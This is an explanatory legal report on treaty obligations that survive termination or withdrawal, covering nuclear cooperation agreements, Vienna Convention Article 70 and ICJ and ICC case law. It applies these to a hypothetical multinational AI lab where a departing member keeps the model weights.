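# Obligations that survive the end of a treaty: nuclear cooperation agreements and a joint AI lab

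## What it means for a treaty duty to survive

International lawyers say that a duty survives a treaty when it still binds a state after the treaty has expired or the state has left it. The state may still have to pay its former partners money, admit inspectors, keep what it learned secret, or refrain from using what it received to build weapons. States have the longest experience with such duties in civil nuclear trade, because uranium and plutonium remain dangerous for far longer than the agreements under which they are shipped. Governments that plan to build artificial intelligence together will face a similar problem.

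In a hypothetical case, state A sells reactor fuel to state B under a 30-year treaty. B promises to use the fuel only to make electricity, to let inspectors count it, to guard it against theft, and to keep A's fuel designs confidential. B runs the fuel through its reactor and then puts it in a storage pond, a deep pool of water that cools the fuel and shields workers from its radiation. In year 31, the treaty has ended but the fuel is still in the pond. What does B still owe A? May B send the inspectors home, extract the plutonium for its army, or publish the designs?

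A 30-year term is realistic. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for the US Congress, lists 26 US civil nuclear agreements, 20 of which have a 30-year term. The agreement with Argentina ends on 16 October 2027 unless the two governments agree to extend it. The puzzle is also an old one. The appendices to a 1965 congressional hearing, *International Agreements for Cooperation* (U.S. Congress, 1965), include an exchange of notes between Brazil and the United States about the safeguard and guarantee provisions of an agreement that had already expired.

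### How a treaty stops

Termination is the end of a treaty for all its parties. The simplest form is expiry, when the treaty's fixed term runs out. Parties can also terminate a treaty by agreeing to end it, by giving notice where the text allows that, or on some other legal ground, such as a serious breach by the other side. The US-British nuclear agreement, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), runs for 30 years, but either government can end it sooner with a year's written notice.

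Withdrawal is one party's exit from a treaty that continues among the others. Neither A nor B can withdraw from their fuel treaty in this sense, because a treaty cannot continue with only one party. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules about treaties, a treaty with many parties does not terminate merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise.

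When a treaty is suspended, it still exists, but the parties stop performing some or all of it for a time. Meanwhile, they must not do anything that would obstruct its resumption.

Trade under a treaty can also stop while the treaty stays in force. If Britain broke certain core articles of the 2018 agreement, the United States could stop cooperating, for example by halting fuel shipments, without ending the agreement or releasing either country from its obligations. Britain has the same right if the United States breaks those articles.

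### What is in the pond, and what B promised about it

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, an isotope that splits readily and releases energy. Enriched uranium contains a higher proportion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out most nuclear inspections worldwide, sets its main threshold at 20 percent. A state can use uranium at or above that level in a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. Fuel for ordinary power stations is well below 20 percent.

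Inside the reactor, some of the far more common isotope uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also serve as the core of a weapon. Spent fuel, which is fuel the reactor has used up, contains leftover uranium, the new plutonium and highly radioactive waste products. Separating out the plutonium requires a chemical process called reprocessing.

The goods have therefore become more sensitive since A delivered them. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA estimates that a state with working, tested facilities would need three to twelve months to turn low-enriched uranium into metal weapon components, but only one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. A rule that ended all of B's duties in year 31 would thus release B just when the material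 had moved closer to weapons use.

A nuclear cooperation agreement is a treaty that sets the conditions on which one party supplies another with nuclear material, equipment or technology. US agreements are called "123 agreements" after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which prescribes their contents. Kerr and Nikitin explain that such an agreement authorises trade but does not guarantee it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, the 26 agreements cover 50 countries, plus the IAEA and the authorities on Taiwan.

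Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring used to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The operator keeps a ledger of its material, inspectors compare the ledger with what they can count and measure, and seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The IAEA describes the aim as deterrence through early detection. Safeguards do not physically stop the state itself from taking the material, and they deter it only while someone has the right to keep checking.

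A no-military-use pledge is a promise not to use supplied items, or material made with them, for weapons or any other military purpose. In the US-British agreement, the pledge rules out naval reactors and depleted-uranium ammunition as well as bombs, but it allows a military base to draw power from the public grid and a military hospital to use medical isotopes.

### Four routes past the end

A duty can outlast its treaty by any of four routes:

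1. It accrued before the end, because of something the parties did while the treaty was running.
2. A survival clause in the treaty preserves it.
3. Another treaty imposes it independently, or custom does, meaning the unwritten rules that states follow as law.
4. Domestic law, a licence or a commercial contract imposes it.

B's fuel may fall under all four, but they lead to different amounts of duty, owed to different people.

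The clearest accrued right is a debt. If B never paid for the fuel it received in year 29, A can still claim the money in year 31, because the default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention ends the duty to perform in the future but leaves existing rights intact. It is much less clear whether a continuing promise, such as the promise to keep the fuel out of weapons, also gives A an existing right.

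A survival clause avoids that argument. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's text of the 2018 agreement provides, in Article 20(3), that six articles continue after termination for as long as any item they cover remains in the territory, or under the jurisdiction or control, of either party. The governments can end them earlier if they agree in writing that the items are no longer usable or recoverable, or if they agree otherwise. If the treaty between A and B had such a clause, the duties would continue because the fuel is still in the pond, and that would settle most of the matter.

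The main independent source is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. If B belongs to it as a state without nuclear weapons, B must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. This duty continues after the fuel treaty ends, but it only partly overlaps with what B promised A. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids B to make nuclear explosives but allows some other military uses. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of naval propulsion: a state can arrange for safeguards not to apply to material while it is used in a submarine reactor, provided the state shows that this use does not conflict with a promise it has given elsewhere under IAEA safeguards. B's old pledge to A could be such a promise. If the pledge ended with the fuel treaty, B could propose to recover uranium from A's fuel and use it in a submarine, which a surviving pledge would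 rule out. B likewise owes to A alone any duty to respect A's veto over reprocessing the fuel or reselling it to a third country.

A's parliament cannot legislate for B, so domestic law works indirectly, by telling A's own officials which deals to make. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires American negotiators to obtain a guaranty that safeguards will continue while the material or equipment stays under the partner's jurisdiction or control, even if the agreement "is terminated or suspended for any reason". Kerr and Nikitin summarise this as safeguards "in perpetuity", which is slightly too strong, because the guaranty lasts only while the partner has jurisdiction or control over the goods.

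Licensing adds a more practical kind of pressure. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a new export, it has to find that IAEA safeguards apply to what the United States exported earlier as well as to the new shipment. A customer that shuts inspectors out of an old storage pond therefore puts its next delivery at risk, although the president can override the finding, subject to review by Congress. This pressure depends on B wanting another delivery, so it is weak if B has decided to buy elsewhere or close its reactors.

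### Three kinds of duty

B made promises of different kinds, and they do not age in the same way.

Some surviving duties are duties to refrain. B must not make weapons with the fuel or put it to military use. B can perform this kind of duty with almost no effort and without a budget or committee, and the duty makes as much sense in year 60 as in year 6, so it is the easiest kind to extend without limit. Its weakness is that outsiders may be unable to tell compliance from a secret violation.

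Others are duties to act, such as admitting inspectors, keeping accounts and guarding the site. These duties make it possible to check compliance with the duty to refrain, but they are harder to keep going because each needs people, money and usually an institution on the other side. Under the 2018 agreement, if the IAEA safeguards on the transferred material stop, the two governments must consult and set up an acceptable alternative. Until one is working, each government may review the design of relevant facilities, demand records, and send personnel acceptable to the other side to account for the material. A minute annexed to the agreement sets out these fallback rights, and the survival clause covers the minute too. Without some arrangement like this, a duty to admit inspectors could remain legally in force after the inspectors' employer had lost its authority to send them.

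The remaining kind is the duty to keep secrets. Under Article 14 of the 2018 agreement, neither government may pass on information it received under the agreement without the other's written consent, except where its own law requires disclosure, and each may use the information only as the agreement allows. Article 20(3) does not preserve Article 14. It preserves Articles 5 to 10, which cover storage, transfer to third countries, reprocessing and enrichment, physical security, peaceful use and safeguards. After the agreement ends, a government that wanted to hold its former partner to secrecy would have to rely on one of the other routes, such as a separate contract or a secrecy statute.

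The omission may have been deliberate. The agreement keeps the most sensitive information out of the exchange. The United States may not transfer "Restricted Data", its legal category for weapons design and related nuclear secrets, and Britain may not transfer information that it has marked "ATOMIC". Article 14 mostly protects commercial and personal information. Article 20(3) would also be a poor fit for secrecy, because it keeps duties in force only while a physical item remains with one of the parties. An inspector can confirm that fuel has left a country, but B's engineers will still know a design they have studied for 30 years, even if B returns or destroys the paper copies. And once someone has published the design, no clause can make it secret again. A secrecy duty therefore needs a different end point, such as a fixed number of years or the date on which the information lawfully becomes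 public.

In year 31, under a treaty drafted like the US-British one, B would still have to keep the fuel out of military hands, guard it and let it be inspected. But the treaty itself would no longer stop B from publishing the fuel designs.

### Model weights and joint labs

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training and needs in order to work. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of money, but the result is a set of files. Anyone who has the files can run the model and modify it, including by removing restrictions its developers built in. They can also make a derivative model by training the original further, merging it with another model, or training a new model on the original's outputs, which is called distillation.

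In this report, a joint lab is an AI laboratory that several states found and govern under a treaty. No such lab exists yet, but there are many plans. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) says the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union has 5 percent, and argues that mid-sized countries could build competitive models by pooling their computers, data and researchers. Its precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. "CERN for AI" has become a popular but loose label. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under that name, ranging from an institute that would only test models to a project that would build them.

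Two developments in 2026 brought the idea closer. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organisation, as reported in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The announced purpose of this intergovernmental organisation is cooperation and governance, not training models. In early December, seven European countries launched EFAI, a non-profit research lab in Paris, with public computing time and 800 million euros in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than one billion euros and the expected start of work as the second quarter of 2027. EFAI is meant to work on frontier models, so not every joint laboratory is still hypothetical. But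 Telecompaper describes it as a public-private venture, and a lab founded by treaty remains a proposal.

Suppose such a lab existed and one member left after ten years with a copy of the weights on its own servers. That member would be in B's position. The other members would want it to refrain from using the model for military purposes or passing it on. They would also want it to act, either by securing the servers and letting inspectors check them or by deleting the copy, and to keep the training methods secret. The founders could write a survival clause for each of these duties, but they would have less to fall back on than A has, because no treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty already limits what states do with AI models.

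## The default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention

If the fuel treaty between A and B has no provision on what happens after it ends, the default rule is Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969. Article 70 releases the parties from future performance but preserves the rights and obligations that past performance created. A promise about how to treat an object that has already been delivered seems to fall under both parts of this rule.

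Some nuclear suppliers and customers are not parties to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and India never joined. The convention also does not apply to agreements that states made before it entered into force in 1980. Article 70 still matters in these cases because governments and courts generally accept that it reflects customary international law.

### Article 70, phrase by phrase

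Article 70 opens with the words "Unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", so the rest of the article is only a default. The parties can preserve more duties than Article 70 would, or fewer, either by including a survival clause in the original text or by negotiating the terms of departure when the treaty ends.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention, gave examples of such clauses in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966). Under a 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, liability for a nuclear accident continues for a certain period after that convention ends if a state licensed the ship while it was in force. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that leaves remains responsible for what it did as a member.

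Article 70 next refers to termination "under its provisions or in accordance with the present Convention", so only a lawful termination releases the parties. If B announced in year 12 that the fuel treaty was over, without any right to end it, the treaty would continue and B would be in breach. A could then terminate the treaty, because Article 60 counts an unjustified repudiation as a material breach. But this would also release B from future performance, since Article 70 makes no exception for the party at fault. This is a good reason for a supplier to halt deliveries but leave the treaty in force, as the 2018 US-British agreement allows.

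Paragraph 1(a) "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform the treaty". A no longer has to ship the fuel planned for year 32, and B no longer has to buy it. The release applies only to future performance, so if A wrongly failed to deliver in year 29, that failure is still a breach in year 31.

Paragraph 1(b) protects any "right, obligation or legal situation of the parties" that arose "through the execution of the treaty" before it ended. "Execution" here means carrying out the treaty, not signing it. "The parties" are the states themselves. The International Law Commission explained that it was not dealing with the "vested interests" of individuals, so a fuel company in A that wants its money has to rely on its contract. A right must also come from performance of the treaty and not from the text alone, and there is serious disagreement about this requirement.

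Paragraph 2 extends the rule to withdrawal from a treaty with many parties. It applies between the departing state and each of the others from the date the withdrawal takes effect, so a state that has given notice remains fully bound until the notice period ends. If one of eight members left a joint lab, it would owe any duty that survived under paragraph 1(b) to each of the other seven separately, and each of them would keep its own accrued duties to the state that left. The full treaty would still apply among the seven.

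### Duties with another source, and treaties on hold

Article 43 confirms that ending a treaty does not impair a duty that international law would impose independently.

Sir Humphrey Waldock, the Commission's special rapporteur (the member who prepares its texts), drafted an early version of this rule in his *Second report on the law of treaties* (1963). He thought the point self-evident but worth writing down, because several major conventions have exit clauses that do not mention it. The Genocide Convention, for instance, does not say that general international law still forbids genocide by a state that leaves. Waldock also made clear that the other source of an obligation could be a second treaty, so the rule covers B's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

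Article 43 creates no duties, however, and it does not expand duties under custom or another treaty to match the treaty that has ended. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows naval reactors, the duties B keeps under Article 43 allow them too. If neither custom nor another treaty covers the subject, the article preserves nothing.

Article 72 governs suspension and requires the parties not to obstruct the treaty's resumption. The International Law Commission's 1966 draft was weaker, ruling out only acts tending to make resumption impossible. If A and B suspended their treaty for two years, routine visits under it could stop, but B would have trouble justifying dissolving A's fuel during that time and mixing it with other material so that nobody could account for it later. Article 70 contains no equivalent duty after termination, which gives a worried supplier another reason to prefer suspension.

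### Treaties with Euratom, the IAEA and other organisations

The 1969 convention covers only treaties between states, but many nuclear agreements have Euratom or the IAEA as a party. The International Law Commission left such treaties out because they have "many special characteristics" and including them would have complicated and delayed the project. It added that the omission did not affect their legal force or any rules that applied to them independently of the convention.

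States adopted a second Vienna convention in 1986 to fill the gap, covering treaties to which international organisations are parties. Its Articles 43, 70 and 72 follow the 1969 text, with organisations added. But decades later the convention still lacked the 35 state ratifications it needed to enter into force. A lawyer arguing about an expired Euratom agreement therefore has to rely on customary international law and cite the 1986 text as evidence of it. The same would apply to agreements between a host country and a joint lab that was itself an international organisation.

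### What the drafters left open

Waldock's 1963 draft of paragraph 1(b) was narrower than the final text. It protected "the validity of any act performed or of any right acquired" under the treaty before termination, but did not mention obligations or legal situations. In his commentary, he described the rule as largely self-evident. The rule's main purpose was to make clear that termination is not retroactive, so it does not make lawful acts unlawful or take away rights a state has already acquired.

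By 1966 the International Law Commission had widened the phrase to "any right, obligation or legal situation", and the states kept that wording. Its commentary on the article does not explain the added nouns. The Commission acknowledged that jurists disagreed about the "exact legal basis" on which rights outlive a treaty, but called this a "theoretical point" and declined to take a position.

The Commission also did not settle what should happen when one party has carried out its side of a treaty and the other has not. Some governments had raised this question about treaties that had become impossible to perform. A's complaint in year 31 about the fuel in the pond would be much the same, because A delivered the fuel long ago and B's side of the bargain has decades to run. The Commission sympathised with the idea of an equitable adjustment, but it thought relations between states were too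 complex for a rule fixed in advance and left the matter to good faith.

### A narrow reading and a broad one

On a narrow reading, paragraph 1(b) protects only completed transactions and claims for past breaches. A promise about the future use of fuel is an "obligation further to perform", so paragraph 1(a) ends it. The promise came from the treaty's text, even if delivery of the fuel gave it something to apply to. Waldock's emphasis on retroactivity fits this reading. So does the structure of the article, because if every continuing promise survived, paragraph 1(a) would release the parties from very little. Nuclear suppliers also negotiate survival clauses, which seems unnecessary if the default rule already preserves these promises.

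On a broad reading, paragraph 1(b) also protects continuing conditions on things already delivered. B had no duty to A concerning that particular fuel before the shipment. A's delivery and B's acceptance created the duty, so it is natural to say that it arose "through the execution of the treaty". The words "obligation" and "legal situation" also fit this reading better than Waldock's draft did. B acquired the fuel subject to a restriction, and the end of the treaty does not give B broader rights to it.

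On survival clauses, a defender of the broad reading can also reply that states often write down what the law already provides. The human rights clause in the Commission's list may be an example. Waldock noted that most treaties with many parties contain no such clause, on the assumption that the general principles will produce the same result.

Both readings lead to the same result on ownership of the fuel. If title passed to B on delivery, that transaction is complete, and A cannot reclaim the fuel merely because the treaty has expired. A would need a separate right of return.

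The two readings give different results for the no-weapons pledge. On the narrow reading, A has no claim of its own if B uses the fuel for a military purpose in year 31, although B may still answer to others under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the broad reading, the pledge still covers A's fuel, and plausibly the plutonium bred from it, but not fuel that B later buys elsewhere.

Even on the broad reading, whether a pledge survives depends on its wording. A promise "not to use material transferred under this agreement" for military purposes attaches to the fuel. A promise to pursue a peaceful nuclear programme sounds like a policy that lasts only as long as the treaty. A pledge that applies only "during the term of this agreement" ends with the treaty, because the treaty has provided otherwise.

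It is harder for A to argue that the duty to admit inspectors survives. Every visit requires B to do something new, such as issue a visa, open a building or produce records, and that is hard to describe as anything but further performance. A can reply that B took the fuel subject to inspection, and that the pledge means little if nobody can check it. This is a good argument for writing a survival clause, but a weaker one about what Article 70 means. The broad reading might well preserve the pledge without the means of verifying it.

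The wording of paragraph 1(b) fits the broad reading better, but that of paragraph 1(a) favors the narrow one. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, has not ruled on which reading applies to nuclear material. A supplier that relied on the default rule could not be sure that the pledge would survive the treaty, and the inspectors' access probably would not. Three lines of cases give some idea of how judges might approach the problem.

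### A boundary that outlasts its treaty

In 1955 France, which then ruled Chad, signed a treaty of friendship with Libya that fixed the frontier by referring to a list of earlier agreements. Either side could end the treaty after 20 years. Libya later claimed a large part of northern Chad and argued that the two countries had never had an agreed boundary. In *Territorial Dispute (Libyan Arab Jamahiriya/Chad)* (1994), the ICJ ruled for Chad. The judges held that an agreed boundary exists independently of the treaty that established it, so it remains even if the treaty ends. Otherwise the expiry of a treaty could reopen a frontier that both sides had treated as settled.

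The case gives the broad reading some support, because a boundary is a legal situation that requires continuous compliance, with each state staying on its own side of the line. But a defender of the narrow reading can also accept the result by treating the agreement on the line as a completed transaction, much like a transfer of title to land.

The judges also relied on a reason specific to territory, the need for stable boundaries. Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* protects that stability too, by barring a state from citing a fundamental change of circumstances to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary. The convention gives no such protection to conditions on traded goods.

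### Compensation without an order to stop

A second dispute tested what a court can still do for a state after a treaty has ended. Iran sued the United States in June 2016 under their 1955 Treaty of Amity, which protected trade and investment between them. On 3 October 2018, the ICJ issued an interim order in another case Iran had brought under the treaty, and the United States gave notice to end it. The treaty ended a year later. The ICJ decided the 2016 case, *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2023), more than three years after that.

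The ICJ could still decide the case because Iran had filed it while the treaty's clause on disputes was in force. The court had held in the *Nottebohm* case of 1953 that a case continues even if a state's consent to the court's jurisdiction expires after the case has begun. Had Iran waited until 2020, its claims for earlier breaches would still have existed, but it would probably have had no court in which to bring them under the treaty. A could likewise be left with an accrued right to compensation that is of limited use because its right to sue ended with the treaty.

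Iran's complaint concerned American laws that allowed victims of terrorism to collect court awards against Iran from the property of Iranian companies, and an executive order that blocked Iranian assets. The ICJ found that the United States had broken several articles of the treaty, partly by disregarding the companies' separate legal identity. The court had no jurisdiction over the claims about Iran's central bank, because the bank did not count as a "company" under the treaty. This was a large loss for Iran, since nearly 1.75 billion dollars of the bank's assets stayed frozen, according to Just Security's *After ICJ's Certain Iranian Assets Judgment*.

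Iran also asked for an order that the United States stop the wrongful acts, and the ICJ unanimously refused. A state has a duty to cease a breach only if the obligation it is breaching "is still in force", and the Treaty of Amity was no longer in force. The ICJ cited the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990. France had promised New Zealand to keep two French agents on a Pacific island for three years, but removed them early. The three years were over by the time the arbitrators ruled, so they found a breach but did not order France to send the agents back.

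The ICJ held by 13 votes to 2 that the United States had to compensate Iran for the breaches the court had found. It gave the two governments 24 months to agree on a sum, after which either could ask the court to set one. Iran had also requested a formal apology, but the judges considered their finding of wrongdoing sufficient.

The refusal to order cessation gives the narrow reading only modest support. Some of the disputed property had been under American restrictions since before the treaty ended, and the judges did not consider whether the treaty still protected it. However, they reasoned from the law of state responsibility and did not cite Article 70 when discussing remedies. The treaty also set general standards for treating foreign businesses, and Iran had not delivered goods to the United States subject to conditions.

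If the same approach governed the fuel treaty, and B had diverted some of the fuel in year 29, A could claim compensation in year 31. Compensation would be a poor remedy for plutonium in a weapons programme, but A could obtain an order that B stop only if it first showed that the pledge had survived. A might instead ask for restitution, meaning a return to the position before the breach, but the 2023 judgment gives little guidance on that.

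### Withdrawal from the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for the gravest crimes, has had to decide what obligations a state still has after leaving. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, replaces the default rule with its own clause. Withdrawal takes effect one year after notice. Under Article 127(2), a state that leaves remains bound by obligations that arose while it was a party, including any money due. It must keep cooperating with investigations and proceedings that began before the withdrawal took effect. Its withdrawal also does not prejudice the continued consideration of "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court" before that date.

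The first test came when Burundi gave notice of withdrawal in October 2016. The ICC's judges authorised an investigation just before the withdrawal took effect a year later. *A Not So Clean Break* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts that the judges found Article 127(2) to be in line with Article 70(1)(b) of the Vienna Convention, and held that Burundi had to cooperate for as long as the investigation lasted and in any proceedings that followed. This supports the broad reading, because the judges linked paragraph 1(b) to a continuing duty to act, and not just to a debt or an old claim. But Article 127(2) expressly covers cooperation, so they did not need to decide what effect Article 70 would have had by itself.

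The Philippines presented a harder case because its withdrawal took effect before the ICC's prosecutor requested a full investigation. The prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, an initial review of whether to seek a full investigation, in February 2018. It concerned killings in the "war on drugs" under President Rodrigo Duterte. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal five weeks later and ceased to be a party on 17 March 2019. The prosecutor requested the full investigation in May 2021, and the judges authorised it that September. Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in March 2025 and surrendered him to the court, where his lawyers argued that it had lost the power to try him.

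In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (22 April 2026), a majority of the appeal judges rejected that argument. They distinguished the existence of jurisdiction, which begins when a state joins, from its exercise in a particular situation. In general, the state must be a party when the court exercises jurisdiction. But Article 127(2) preserves the court's power over matters already under consideration, and the majority held that a preliminary examination is such a matter. The court could therefore try Duterte for crimes he allegedly committed while the Philippines was a member.

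According to Ochoa, the majority relied heavily on the purpose of the Rome Statute. It reasoned that a treaty meant to end impunity could not sensibly let a state escape by giving notice as soon as the prosecutor began to look at it. The majority also wanted to keep the right to withdraw meaningful, so under its reading the court cannot begin considering a matter after a withdrawal takes effect.

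*Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze* (2026) agreed that Article 127 governs withdrawal but argued that a matter comes under the court's consideration only when judges authorise an investigation, because a preliminary examination is too informal. Lordkipanidze thought that one year's notice gave the prosecutor enough time to finish the examination and obtain authorisation. If a preliminary examination were enough, he argued, the prosecutor could trigger the court's jurisdiction at any later date, which would make the limits in Article 127 meaningless.

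His point about time has some force, since more than two years passed between the Philippines' exit and the prosecutor's request. But his solution would reward a state that withdrew quickly and obstructed the review for a year. Although the treaty's exit clause is detailed, judges were still arguing over the meaning of "matter" eight years after the notice of withdrawal. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by stating whether a preliminary examination counts as one.

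The majority's ruling has allowed the case to proceed. Judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity the next day, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026), and later found Duterte fit to stand trial. He pleaded not guilty when the trial opened on 30 November 2026, according to AFP's *Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial* (2026). His lawyer still argued the following day that the court had "supplanted" the jurisdiction of the Philippines, according to CNA's *Duterte's lawyer tells ICC his case should be tossed out* (2026).

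## How survival clauses are written and whether they can be cancelled

Congress requires American negotiators to settle, in the agreement itself, part of the question of which obligations on exported fuel continue after the agreement ends, so that part does not depend on how a court would apply Article 70. Section 123a of the Atomic Energy Act lists nine requirements for a nuclear cooperation agreement. Only the first, the guaranty of continuing safeguards, expressly outlasts the agreement. How long the other eight last depends mostly on what the two governments write.

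### Eight requirements without an end date

Requirement (2) in the U.S. Code calls for IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities in a state without nuclear weapons. It is a condition of "continued United States nuclear supply", so it loses its force once the United States has nothing more to deliver.

Requirements (3) to (8) concern particular goods, and none has a time limit. The recipient promises not to use the goods for explosives or any other military purpose (3), pass them on without American consent (5), or reprocess or enrich them without approval (7). It also promises to guard them (6) and to store plutonium and highly enriched uranium only at sites the United States has approved (8). Requirement (4) gives the United States the right to demand the goods back. Requirement (9) extends all the other rules to plants and material that the recipient produces with sensitive American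 technology, so its duration depends on theirs.

The statute requires inspections to continue after the agreement ends, but leaves it unclear whether the recipient is still bound by its promise not to use the goods for military purposes. A lawyer could argue from the broad reading of Article 70 that it is, but negotiators have generally avoided relying on that argument by writing a survival clause that covers most of the nine subjects.

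The president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it. An ordinary agreement can take effect if Congress does nothing.

### The parts of a clause

A survival clause has to specify which events trigger it, which articles continue, which goods they cover, when they stop applying, and who decides disputes. Four agreements show how differently governments have done this.

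The US-Japan *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, in force since 1988, has a long list of articles that remain in force after it ends. The US-India *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, signed in 2008, had to combine the survival of obligations with India's demand for a secure fuel supply. The third agreement is the US-British one of 2018. The fourth, which Australia and Russia signed in 2007, has no list of surviving articles in the text on the Australian foreign ministry's page, *Australia-Russian Federation Agreement on Cooperation in the Use of Nuclear Energy*.

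| Agreement | Events covered | What continues | When it stops | Disputes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Japan | Suspension or termination of the agreement or of any cooperation | Definitions, storage, transfers, reprocessing, enrichment, security, peaceful use, safeguards, long-term consents, return, disputes | The item lawfully leaves, the IAEA finds the material used up or irrecoverable, or the parties agree | Arbitration if both agree |
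| United States and India | Termination, expiry or withdrawal | "Corrective measures" if fuel is cut off, reprocessing and enrichment, storage, transfers, security, peaceful use, safeguards, disputes | No covered item remains, or the parties agree that the nuclear material is unusable | Negotiation only |
| United States and Britain | Termination or expiry of the agreement or of any cooperation | Storage, transfers, reprocessing, enrichment, security, peaceful use, safeguards | No covered item remains, or the parties agree in writing | Dispute article not preserved |
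| Australia and Russia | Termination, suspension or expiry of the agreement or of any cooperation | All obligations concerning transferred items | The item is unusable, irrecoverable or lawfully transferred, or the parties agree in writing | Probably binding arbitration at either side's request |

The events that a survival clause covers matter because trade often stops long before a treaty does. On 3 September 2014, after Russia's purported annexation of Crimea, Australia suspended uranium sales to Russia until further notice. Under the 2007 clause, halting cooperation does not release Russia from its obligations over Australian uranium it already has. The US-Indian clause does not mention suspension. If only deliveries stop, this omission makes no difference, because the agreement is still in force. But if the two governments suspended the agreement itself, they would have to work out from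 its other articles and the general law which duties continued during the suspension.

The lists of surviving articles protect customers as well as suppliers. Article 11 of the US-Japanese agreement commits both governments to long-term consent arrangements, so Japan does not need a new American decision for every shipment. Kerr and Nikitin report that Japan received 30 years' advance consent under these arrangements to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. The US-Indian clause likewise preserves the article giving both governments' consent to reprocessing under agreed procedures. If a clause kept the supplier's veto but not the consent it had given, the customer would have less freedom after the treaty ended than before.

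The US-Indian clause also preserves Article 7, which forbids each side to pass transferred information or material to unauthorised persons or beyond its own jurisdiction without agreement. Britain has no comparable surviving duty under the 2018 text. But the US-Indian clause, like the British one, lasts only while physical items remain, so if India had received only drawings, the duty would end with the treaty.

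All four agreements cover material produced from the original goods, such as plutonium bred in the fuel. The Australian-Russian clause is the least clear, because it preserves obligations "in respect of" items "transferred while the Agreement was in force". Russia could argue that nobody transferred the plutonium, since it formed later in a Russian reactor. Australia would have the stronger argument, because one of the obligations attached to its uranium is the rule in Article V that extends the agreement to later generations of material, but a few more words in the clause would have prevented the dispute.

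The agreements differ mainly in who decides when the obligations end. Under the US-Japanese agreement, they normally end when the IAEA finds that material is used up or irrecoverable, but they continue while either government disputes the finding. The US-Indian clause requires both governments to agree that material is unusable, so the United States can refuse. India and Canada's *Agreement Between the Government of the Republic of India and the Government* (posted in 2023) requires only an IAEA finding for nuclear material.

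Dispute settlement is the weakest part, though Iran's case against the United States showed how much it can matter. The United States and India must negotiate promptly, but neither can force the other before a tribunal. The 2018 US-British agreement allows arbitration only if both governments consent, and its survival clause does not preserve even that article. The US-Japanese clause preserves arbitration by consent, with the president of the International Court of Justice filling any vacancy on the tribunal. Only the Australian-Russian text lets one government insist on binding arbitration, after 12 months of failed negotiations.

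### The suppliers' common rule

A customer could try to avoid a long survival clause by buying from a less demanding supplier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states that the United States set up after India's 1974 nuclear test, tries to prevent this. Its members follow common export guidelines, which several of them sent to the IAEA in January 1978 and the agency circulated as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (IAEA, 1978).

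The guidelines take their rule on duration from a 1973 IAEA formula. Safeguards on supplied items should last as long as the recipient actually uses them. Safeguards on nuclear material, including any the recipient produces from it, should last until the IAEA ends them under its normal rules. *Questions Linger about India's Safeguards* (Rust, 2008) describes this as a requirement of safeguards "in perpetuity", consistent with US law.

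The rule covers only safeguards, not the supplier's other rights. It is also a political commitment, not a treaty, so an exporter that ignored it would face complaints from other members but no legal claim under the guidelines. The group can also make exceptions. In September 2008 it exempted India from some of its guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012), this left decisions about nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments.

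### The right of return

A right of return lets a supplier demand its goods back. Section 123a(4) requires that the United States have this right if its partner detonates a nuclear explosive device or ends an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards. The right also covers plutonium and other special nuclear material produced with the goods. The expiry of the cooperation agreement does not trigger it, so even with this right, A could not reclaim its fuel in year 31 just because the agreement had expired.

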